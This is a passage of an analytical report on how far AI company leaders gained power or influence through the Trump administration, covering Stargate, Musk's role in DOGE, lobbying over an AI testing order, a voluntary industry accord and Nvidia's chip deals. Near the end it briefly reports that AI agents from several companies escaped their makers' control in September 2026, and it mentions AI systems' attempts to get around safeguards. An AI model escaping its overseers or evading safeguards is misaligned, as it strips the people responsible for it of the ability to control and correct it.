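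The project depended on the US Commerce Department, which must grant Nvidia an export licence before it can send its most advanced chips to the Emirates. Without those chips, the campus would be of little use. Congress doesn't vote on individual licences, so the administration has a lot of freedom to grant or refuse them. It also keeps some leverage after construction starts, because the chips arrive in batches. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the first batch had reached the country by May 2026 and more were on the way.

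The ambassador also described what the United States was getting. He said his country had already invested a trillion dollars there, had committed another $1.4 trillion over ten years, and was "all in on American tech" and not hedging. These figures are his, and they cover far more than AI. Trump's administration allowed the chip exports, and in return a rich government promised to invest in the United States and keep buying American technology.

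The campus's close association with the United States has also made it a military target. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were splitting the 5-gigawatt campus into smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that an executive at a state-owned AI company said in October that work on the first phase had never stopped, and describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished.

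Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the Emirates and a brother of the country's president. He also chairs MGX, which invested in the American Stargate, and G42, which is building the Emirati one. Altman has to persuade Oracle to borrow, Texas to issue permits and the Energy Department to provide land, and any of them can refuse, whereas Sheikh Tahnoun can pursue business and security aims with the same decision. He also doesn't have to worry about betrayal by his partner in government, at least while he has his brother's confidence. The National argues that the Emirates' real advantage is coordination, because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

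Sheikh Tahnoun's position is closer to a merger of business and state than to an alliance between them. He still depends on foreigners, since G42 doesn't make its own advanced chips and OpenAI's models are stronger than anything developed in the Emirates. He also isn't the head of government. But his position shows what an American company leader and president would have to achieve by agreement, and how many independent people would have to go along.

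Altman has meanwhile become a familiar partner of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use AI in planning oil production. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the crown prince attended the signing and met Altman. That relationship could survive a change of US president if the next administration keeps licensing chip exports.

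### Endorsement, industrial policy or coalition?

Altman gained little on the day of the announcement. The Abilene data center was already under construction, the partners had signed, and Microsoft had loosened its terms with OpenAI. The president's endorsement may have made lenders and local officials more willing to talk to OpenAI, but the financing troubles of 2025 suggest that it didn't persuade them to offer generous terms.

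By late 2026 he had gained two things he could hardly have got without the executive branch: a future campus on federal land, with a power plant the administration had secured in negotiations with Japan, and the use of advanced American chips in Abu Dhabi. Neither gives him authority over any official or protects him from a court. He also doesn't own much of what he uses. SB Energy will own the Ohio campus, and Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

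Trump gained a $500 billion headline on his first full day in office and public credit for a decision that others had mostly made already. He could later present the project as a success of his trade policy and Gulf diplomacy. The published terms give him no special access to OpenAI's models and no say over how they behave. If OpenAI had pulled out a month later, he would have been embarrassed but lost no power, and he had other investors to announce. At the same event he mentioned $20 billion from the Dubai property company DAMAC and claimed nearly $3 trillion of new investment in total.

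Trump hasn't come to depend on OpenAI, so Stargate doesn't look like a coalition. If anything, OpenAI depends on him for land and licences. The January announcement is best described as an endorsement without a subsidy. What followed in Ohio and Abu Dhabi looks like industrial policy, in which a government uses land, diplomacy and export rules to help an industry it favours. Some of the favours are very large and leave much to the administration's discretion, but the Ohio lease will probably outlast this presidency, unlike a purely personal deal. Nothing known about Stargate suggests that Altman and Trump were trying to gain unchecked power together.

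The same press conference showed how such favours could become part of a more personal bargain. A reporter asked about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which needed the government's permission to keep operating in the United States. Trump said the company was worthless without a permit and worth perhaps a trillion dollars with one. He suggested that a buyer give the United States half of the company in return for the permit, and Ellison, standing next to him, said it sounded like a good deal. A president could offer a similar bargain to a company that needs federal land or chip licences, asking for control over its AI models instead of a share of the business.

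## How much power did Elon Musk gain through the Department of Government Efficiency?

Elon Musk of xAI joined Trump's government, unlike Altman, who got land and chip licences from Trump without joining. For about four months in 2025, Musk advised the president from inside the White House and was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Its staff went into federal agencies, read their records and pressed them to cancel contracts and cut jobs. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump in public the following week, but by September 2026 he was sitting next to the president again.

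Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, according to federal campaign filings, most of it through a group he had set up to help elect Trump. He also campaigned for Trump almost daily on X, the social network he owned. KOGO's *Department Of Government Efficiency Shuts Down* (2025) recounts that Trump announced DOGE on 12 November 2024, a week after the election, and chose Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead it. Ramaswamy dropped out before the work began. AI had little to do with any of this. Musk's AI company, xAI, was young at the time, and Trump could have got models at least as good from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

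### What the law let him do

DOGE was not a federal department, because only Congress can create one. Trump's order of 20 January 2025, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed an existing White House technology office and set up a temporary organisation inside it that would close on 4 July 2026. Each agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

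The order left the power to cancel contracts and dismiss people with the agency heads, not DOGE. Two further orders in February told agencies to consult their DOGE teams about hiring, contracts and grants, but agency heads could still say no.

Members of DOGE's agency teams were employees of the agency, so they could work in its systems and draft decisions for its head to sign. DOGE could therefore send a recommendation from the White House to an agency where its own recruits were already advising the person who would decide.

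Musk was a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of government work a year. The status let him keep running his companies and file his financial disclosures confidentially. Conflict-of-interest law still applied, so without a waiver he could not work on matters that affected his own finances. His title was senior adviser to the president. Government lawyers told the courts that he didn't run DOGE and that Amy Gleason was its administrator, but Trump told Congress on 4 March that Musk headed it.

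### From reading records to running agencies

The Social Security Administration holds bank details, medical histories and tax information on nearly everyone in the United States. DOGE staff arrived there soon after the January order and asked for access that career officials considered unprecedented, including to records that identified individuals. According to the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a standoff followed, career officials resigned, and a new acting head gave DOGE the access it had requested.

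Something similar happened at the Treasury, which sends out most federal payments. David Lebryk, the senior career official there, left at the end of January after resisting a request for access to the payment system. The Treasury later admitted that it had briefly and mistakenly given one DOGE engineer permission to change the system as well as read it. Musk couldn't overrule either agency's civil servants on his own authority, but Trump's appointees could, and in the first months they usually sided with DOGE.

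People with access to the records could also use them for political ends. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court in the Social Security case that a member of the agency's DOGE team had signed a data agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency said it had seen no evidence that anyone had given the group any data. Nothing suggests that Musk knew of the agreement.

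DOGE's influence was greatest at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which Congress had created to run foreign aid. Musk posted that he was feeding the agency "into the wood chipper". Within weeks, most of its staff were on leave or dismissed and its headquarters had closed. Jeremy Lewin, who had led the DOGE team there, became the agency's chief operating officer, which gave him the kind of authority that DOGE itself lacked.

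DOGE did not always prevail. It marked for termination a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites, but Pentagon officials kept the contract after meeting DOGE staff and explaining its purpose. In March 2025 DOGE also listed 679 office leases for termination, but by the following January it had taken 415 off the list because the government had decided to stay in those offices.

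Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs DOGE itself eliminated. Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, said about 317,000 people left the federal civilian workforce in 2025 and 68,000 joined. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many under a buyout offer that resembled one Musk had made at Twitter. Some would have left anyway, and others lost their jobs through orders that Trump's cabinet would probably have issued without Musk.

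### How much of the work did AI do?

DOGE made some crude attempts to use AI as cheap government labour. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs had written a program that used an older general-purpose AI model to identify contracts the department could do without. The program gave the model only the first few pages of each contract, and the model sometimes produced a false price, so contracts worth $35,000 could appear to be worth $34 million. The program flagged about 2,000 contracts. The department said its staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything.

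The Washington Post reported the next month on a second tool, meant to review about 200,000 federal rules and select half of them for removal. DOGE had begun using it at the housing department and the consumer finance regulator.

Both tools sorted documents, and neither gave an order that a human official would have refused. Neither required exclusive access to AI, since anyone could buy models of that quality. If DOGE had used the models available in late 2026, it would have made fewer of these mistakes and could have read whole contracts, but it would still have needed an official to sign the termination.

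### Claimed and verified savings

Musk first aimed to save $2 trillion, then lowered the target to $1 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed to have saved $215 billion, about half of it from contracts, grants and leases that it listed on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked that half in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

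| Item | What DOGE claimed | What the GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion from 13,476 terminations | $27.4 billion of this came from 2,503 contracts that nobody had terminated |
| Grants | $49.2 billion from 15,887 terminations | No way to verify the method behind 96% of the sum |
| Leases | $113 million from 264 terminations | The entries added up to $53.5 million, of which $15.3 million came from leases the government was already ending |

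The auditors also examined 21 contracts at the Pentagon and the health department. Agencies had withdrawn $77.8 million of committed money from these contracts. DOGE had claimed savings of more than $5.8 billion on just six of them, including $1.7 billion for the medical support contract that it had agreed to leave alone. Some of the difference may still become savings. The Air Force, for example, lowered the maximum value of one contract by $3.75 billion, though an official said it could raise the limit again if it needed the work. The sample wasn't representative, so it would be wrong to apply its ratio to the whole $61 billion.

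Total federal commitments for contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $2.04 trillion in fiscal 2025, although fiscal 2025 began almost four months before Trump took office. Congress, which controls spending, voted in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid.

DOGE did not answer the GAO's questions or agree to an interview, and its temporary organisation had closed by the time the auditors finished. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters, one of the two Democrats who had asked for the audit, called the whole DOGE effort slapdash and deceptive.

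### Did Musk advise or command?

The administration argued that Musk only gave advice and that other people made the decisions. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the Senate to confirm the most senior federal officers, and it had not confirmed Musk. That didn't matter if he was only an adviser, but if he was giving the orders, much of DOGE's work might have been unlawful.

Judge Theodore Chuang ruled against Musk on 18 March 2025 in a lawsuit by 26 current and former USAID workers. According to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025), he found that Musk had "firm control over DOGE" and had probably used enough authority to need Senate confirmation. He ordered DOGE to restore the workers' email and payment systems and to do nothing more at the agency without permission from an authorised official. He also thought the rapid shutdown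 had deprived elected lawmakers of their right to decide whether to close an agency they had created (Fortune, 2025).

The ruling lasted ten days, until a panel of three appeal judges suspended it on 28 March in the Fourth Circuit's *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025). Two of them thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser who carried out the president's policies. They relied partly on Chuang's finding that USAID officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had approved or ratified most of the disputed decisions. The evidence that Musk had acted without them consisted of news reports and his own posts. The third judge agreed only with the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency* (2025) notes that the panel was divided over the strength of the constitutional challenge.

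Ratification doesn't show who made the decision, even if it settles the legal point. An official who signs a list of cancelled contracts may have studied it, or may have assumed he would be fired for refusing.

Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was more sceptical of the adviser defence. In *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), she let a group of states continue their case, and Law & Crime quotes her objection to a powerful official who is an "adviser" in name only. In a later *State of New Mexico v. Musk* opinion, in March 2026, she allowed a similar case by four nonprofit groups to proceed. The government had argued that Musk held no office because no law had created one. Chutkan replied that, by that reasoning, a president could avoid Senate confirmation by illegally creating a post and filling it himself.

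At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither opinion establishes that Musk gave orders. She also said her court could not reverse past grant cancellations or dismissals, because Congress had assigned those disputes elsewhere. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, her ruling would mainly restrain what DOGE did next.

Musk's testimony might have helped show how much power he had. Chuang had allowed the USAID workers' lawyers to question Musk under oath, but an appeals panel blocked the questioning by two votes to one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026).

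The courts were also slow to settle who could read the data. Orrick's *Fourth Circuit grants stay pending appeal in federal privacy case* (2025) reports that in April 2025 appeal judges suspended an order that had kept DOGE out of records at the Treasury, the personnel office and the Education Department. The Supreme Court suspended the Social Security order that June. In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit cancelled the Social Security order, but a majority held that people whose files DOGE had opened could sue.

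By then, almost 15 months had passed since Trump created DOGE. Its staff had gained access to the records within weeks, and a later judgment could not make them forget what they had read.

Trump held the final authority. At a cabinet meeting on 6 March 2025, after several secretaries had complained about Musk, Trump told them that they were in charge of their own departments and that Musk's team could only advise. This instruction reduced Musk's power without any court having to intervene. No court or auditor has found that the two men were trying to gain unchecked power together.

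### What xAI gained

The best-documented benefit to xAI is small. In September 2025 the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer xAI's Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to charge a dollar, and Google 47 cents, so xAI got roughly the same access to the civilian market as its competitors. A Pentagon contract that July had also put it on equal terms with those three companies. Both deals came after Musk had left the government and quarrelled with Trump.

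However, there are signs that xAI was favoured in the purchasing deal. Wired reported that officials dropped xAI from their plans in July after Grok posted antisemitic messages, and that staff received an internal email in August telling them to restore it on White House instructions. If the report is right, xAI had a real advantage, but that doesn't show that Musk's work at DOGE earned it.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE staff were using a customised Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed anyone to use a particular product. Reuters could not establish what data had gone into the system. Critics have also suggested that xAI might train its models on federal records, which would be worth far more to the company than a 42-cent contract. Nobody has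 produced evidence that it did.

Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee estimated in April 2025 that Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential penalties and other liabilities from federal agencies when Trump took office. Musk could gain that much if the agencies dropped everything, but most of the amount concerned Tesla, SpaceX and his other businesses.

Those businesses also gave Musk most of his leverage. NASA relied on SpaceX's Dragon capsule to carry astronauts to the space station, and the armed forces relied on the company's rockets and satellites. X gave him an audience, and his fortune could pay for a primary challenge to almost any Republican in Congress. The president could buy what xAI's Grok offered elsewhere. But SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was buying xAI, according to Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026), so a president who wants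 to punish the AI company now has to deal with the company that launches the government's satellites.

### Two milder forms of office

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and old colleague of Musk's, became Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. Like Musk, he was a special government employee, but he counted only the days he did government work toward the 130-day limit, so he could stay long after Musk left. The White House gave him ethics waivers to work on AI policy while keeping some investments, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. Sacks could recommend policy and draft orders for Trump to sign, but he had no teams inside the agencies and no right to their records. He also didn't run a frontier AI company, so he had no models of his own to bargain with.

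In June 2025 the Army gave four technology executives an even more limited role, commissioning them into the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to give part-time advice on technology. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. None of them ran a frontier AI company or commanded troops. Critics objected that their employers sold to the military, or hoped to. But unlike Musk, a lieutenant colonel has a superior officer and a defined place in the chain of command.

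### After the quarrel

Musk said goodbye in the Oval Office on 30 May 2025, at about the time his 130 days ran out. The next day Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to lead NASA. Musk then attacked Trump's tax and spending bill because it would increase the deficit. On 5 June he wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with his companies. Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule but withdrew the threat within hours.

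Trump signed the bill on 4 July. Musk announced a new political party the next day but did little to build it. However much Musk's money and network had helped in the election, Trump could now govern and pass laws against his wishes. Measured by who depended on whom, their partnership was lopsided even while it lasted, because Musk needed the president's backing every day to get anything done in Washington, while Trump could replace him with ordinary officials.

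DOGE continued after Musk left government, but not as a central body. Kupor said in November 2025 that it no longer existed in that form, and Ma (2025) reported that its leading officials had moved to other federal offices. Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found it still active some weeks after its official end date of 4 July 2026. What remains of DOGE is part of the executive branch, and Musk has no known authority over it.

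The quarrel hurt Musk's companies much less than it hurt his own position. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after Trump's threat and decided that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them. Musk and Trump shook hands at a memorial service that September, and in November Trump nominated Isaacman again. Musk sat on the president's left at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and signed that day's voluntary safety accord for xAI.

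In June 2025, a company leader with only an AI model to offer would have been in a much weaker position than Musk. Trump could have replaced Grok quickly, but SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft ready to carry astronauts to the International Space Station.

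## How far have AI company leaders shaped policy through access to the president?

Musk spent four months inside the government, while other AI company leaders have had to rely on phone calls, dinners and donations. A company leader influenced a decision if it changed after he contacted the president, changed in the direction he wanted, and probably wouldn't have changed otherwise. Critics tend to use a weaker test, crediting leaders with whatever Trump did after the contact. Reporters can often establish the first two conditions, but the third requires a guess about what Trump would have done without the contact. The best evidence is usually what he was about to do beforehand.

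### The testing order Trump didn't sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump indefinitely postponed signing an executive order on testing advanced AI models. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily submitted their most capable models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Many people in Washington had thought the order was settled, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

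David Sacks had given up his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order that week. He reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it, then phoned Trump. Politico reported that Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly made similar calls. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

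The decision changed on the day of Sacks's call, in the direction all three men wanted. It probably wouldn't have changed without the lobbying, since guests had been invited to watch the signing, which suggests that Trump expected to go ahead. He also had political reasons to sign. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that week to ask for tests before release. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published the next day, 79% of Republican voters wanted the same, though the institute campaigns on AI risk and had an interest in that result.

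It is much harder to say whether a company leader changed the outcome. Trump may have made up his mind after hearing only from Sacks, who doesn't run an AI company. Trump's officials were also divided. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests, and the White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked an economic adviser who suggested approving AI models the way the government approves drugs.

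The victory was also short-lived. In June Trump issued a new order with up to 30 days of vetting instead of 90. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), Revolving Door Project's hostile guide to the people behind Trump's AI policy, calls it a "gutted version". But officials spent the same month deciding which customers could use the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is much closer to a licensing system than anything in the order Sacks had objected to. The lobbying very probably caused the postponement and may have shortened the vetting period. At a rough guess, there is a one in three chance that Musk's or Zuckerberg's call was necessary.

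### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Several AI companies had wanted something like this, because one light national standard is easier to comply with than dozens of state ones. OpenAI had argued for overriding state rules shortly before Trump signed. The Revolving Door Project also cites a Bloomberg report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI, influenced the order's contents. It repeats a former White House official's claim that the firm's main lobbyist could veto any AI proposal. That claim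 is hard to believe, because a lobbyist with such a veto would probably have stopped the testing order before it got as far as a signing ceremony.

There is perhaps a four in five chance that Trump would have signed a similar order without the company leaders and investors. Sacks had already promoted the idea in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into that summer's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. After Congress refused, an executive order was the obvious remaining option. Company leaders did get a decision they wanted, and investors may have improved its wording.

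The order also did less than it appeared to, because a president can't repeal a state law. A year later, the administration had no statute or court ruling that overrode one. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group asked the governor to veto it. The most promising bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding certain duties for AI developers. In November, one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws in force.

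The industry partly succeeded in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Legal action by a company and the president's lawyers against the same law is closer to partnership than a phone call is. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the old law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have helped him do what he already wanted.

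### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the one-page accord of 29 September 2026, the companies that signed promise to set up internal controls that watch for dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into other people's systems. They also promise an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee it all. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, though the signatories accept that governments might later write them into law.

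Six company leaders signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord: Zuckerberg, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Nobody has reported that Trump punished them for it.

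The companies seem to have written much of Trump's AI industry pledge themselves. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Gold's account relies on "a source familiar", so it needs some caution. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and they talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then suggested to Huang that the big companies agree on some principles before their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped to bring in the others.

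If this is right, Zuckerberg had a lot of influence over the document, but it is less clear that he changed any policy. A few hours before the signing, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support "guardrails", and there is no sign that the accord replaced binding rules he had been planning. Trump already preferred self-regulation, and Zuckerberg probably gave him a text to announce. The accord may have been more useful against Congress, since company leaders could now tell legislators that they had already agreed to audits.

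Trump also gained something from the accord. The midterm elections were five weeks away and data centres had become unpopular. He told reporters that the executives had agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs near their sites (Business Standard, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both sides got something, but neither would have lost much power if the deal had fallen through.

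On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. The companies aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As far as anyone has announced, each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

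### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced an AI policy task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The force must report to Trump within 120 days on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and the effects of too much regulation.

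None of the people named in that account runs an AI company, though the industry does have allies in the group. Sacks is an outside participant, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. But under its charter, the force must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts by their systems to get around safeguards. If Clayton recommends such a requirement and Trump rejects it after a call from a company leader, that would be much better evidence of influence than the accord.

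### Nvidia's price for selling to China

Nvidia supplies chips to the frontier AI companies and doesn't usually compete with them, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, isn't a company leader in the sense used here. His dealings with Trump are included because the terms were unusually explicit. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and within a week Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share.

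Huang probably influenced the first decision, which reversed a three-month-old ban. The main reason for doubt is that the United States was also negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of that deal. The share goes to the government, not to Trump himself. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The bargain is still a useful precedent for anyone who worries about coalitions, because a president used a national security power to get something from a company and its chief executive negotiated the price in person.

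Trump later did Huang a more personal favour. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members directly. Lobbying for Huang was roughly what a coalition partner would do, but Trump may also have had ordinary reasons to want stability at the country's most important chip company. Nobody has reported what, if anything, Huang promised in return. The scandal has meanwhile strengthened support in Congress for stricter controls on chip exports, which Nvidia opposes.

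### Donations, dinners and a seat at the G7

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration. Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave the same amount, and the inaugural committee raised about $239 million in total, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission. For companies of this size, a $1 million donation is a courtesy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) adds that technology companies settled lawsuits with Trump for millions of dollars and gave money for his White House ballroom. Axios suggests these overtures helped the companies, citing a mild court ruling on Google's search monopoly among its examples. But a judge made that decision, so it can't count as a favour from Trump.

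MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, reported $25 million from Brockman and his wife in the second half of 2025, far less than Musk gave to Trump's side. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on politics as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) The couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the Brockmans' total for the election cycle at $50 million and that of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, at $116 million.

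Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main committee's filing shows only $50.3 million raised directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), but a network like this also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic and Amodei. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million to help him win a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the effort against him, and Bores lost. OpenAI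 employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

All this money went to candidates and campaign groups, so it is poor evidence of influence over the president. The money also doesn't seem to have been necessary for access. Amodei was funding the campaign for stricter rules, yet he attended the same White House lunch as Brockman and signed the same accord.

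Trump has generally given access freely. On 4 September 2025 he invited about two dozen technology leaders, including Altman, Zuckerberg and Pichai, to dinner at the White House and asked several of them how much they would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone then picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. At that dinner, Trump seems to have influenced Zuckerberg rather than the other way around.

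At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sat on either side of Trump at a working lunch. Amodei sat next to the host, President Emmanuel Macron. Altman also met separately with many of the national leaders. AI companies can't tax or imprison people as states can, though Axios' *New global order* compares them to nation-states, and Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". He asked for an international forum to agree on standards for testing AI, and Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States, but the accord Trump launched three months later created neither.

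### Did Trump already agree with them?

Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, offered Axios two explanations for the administration's friendliness towards technology companies. The uncharitable one is that executives have "cozied up to the White House" and are controlling policy. The charitable one is that AI is so new and disruptive that officials have to rethink how they regulate technology. A simpler explanation is that Trump dislikes regulation and wants to beat China, and would have followed much the same policy if he had never met an AI executive. He revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, before most of the lobbying described here. But Andreessen also hated Biden's order, so even this early decision doesn't show who persuaded whom.

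We can tell the two explanations apart only when company leaders want something Trump doesn't. That happened in September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had escaped their makers' control. Amodei called on the leading firms to slow down, and Altman and Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Although Musk had spent more than $445 million on that year's elections, Trump refused, saying he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The heads of three frontier AI companies couldn't persuade the president to slow their own industry down, so they don't control his AI policy.

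However, Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger, so Trump's refusal was also what two of his guests wanted. Because the industry is divided, some company leader would get what he wanted even if Trump decided every AI question by tossing a coin, and that leader would usually have been to dinner at the White House. A list of decisions that pleased somebody in the industry is therefore weak evidence of a coalition. Showing a coalition would take one leader who wins repeatedly, including when the president initially disagrees, and a president who needs something from him.

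No single AI company leader fits the role of partner well. Musk sided with Zuckerberg in May 2026 but opposed him in September. OpenAI supported the testing order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and its president was paying for a campaign against candidates whom Anthropic's chief executive was paying to elect. Zuckerberg has the best record, since he was on the winning side in May, drafted the accord and got the pace he wanted. But those are only three decisions, and Trump clearly changed course in only one, for a few weeks. Trump would find it inconvenient to lose access to Facebook and Instagram, which suspended him after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but nobody has reported that Zuckerberg offered him anything through those platforms or threatened to withhold anything.

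The companies are divided, so "the AI industry" isn't a single partner with one set of demands, though a coalition with one of them is still possible.

Trump also pressures the companies over things they never asked for. In September he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that forcing public companies to use it could violate the First Amendment. The article also describes Musk correcting himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

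### What the midterms changed

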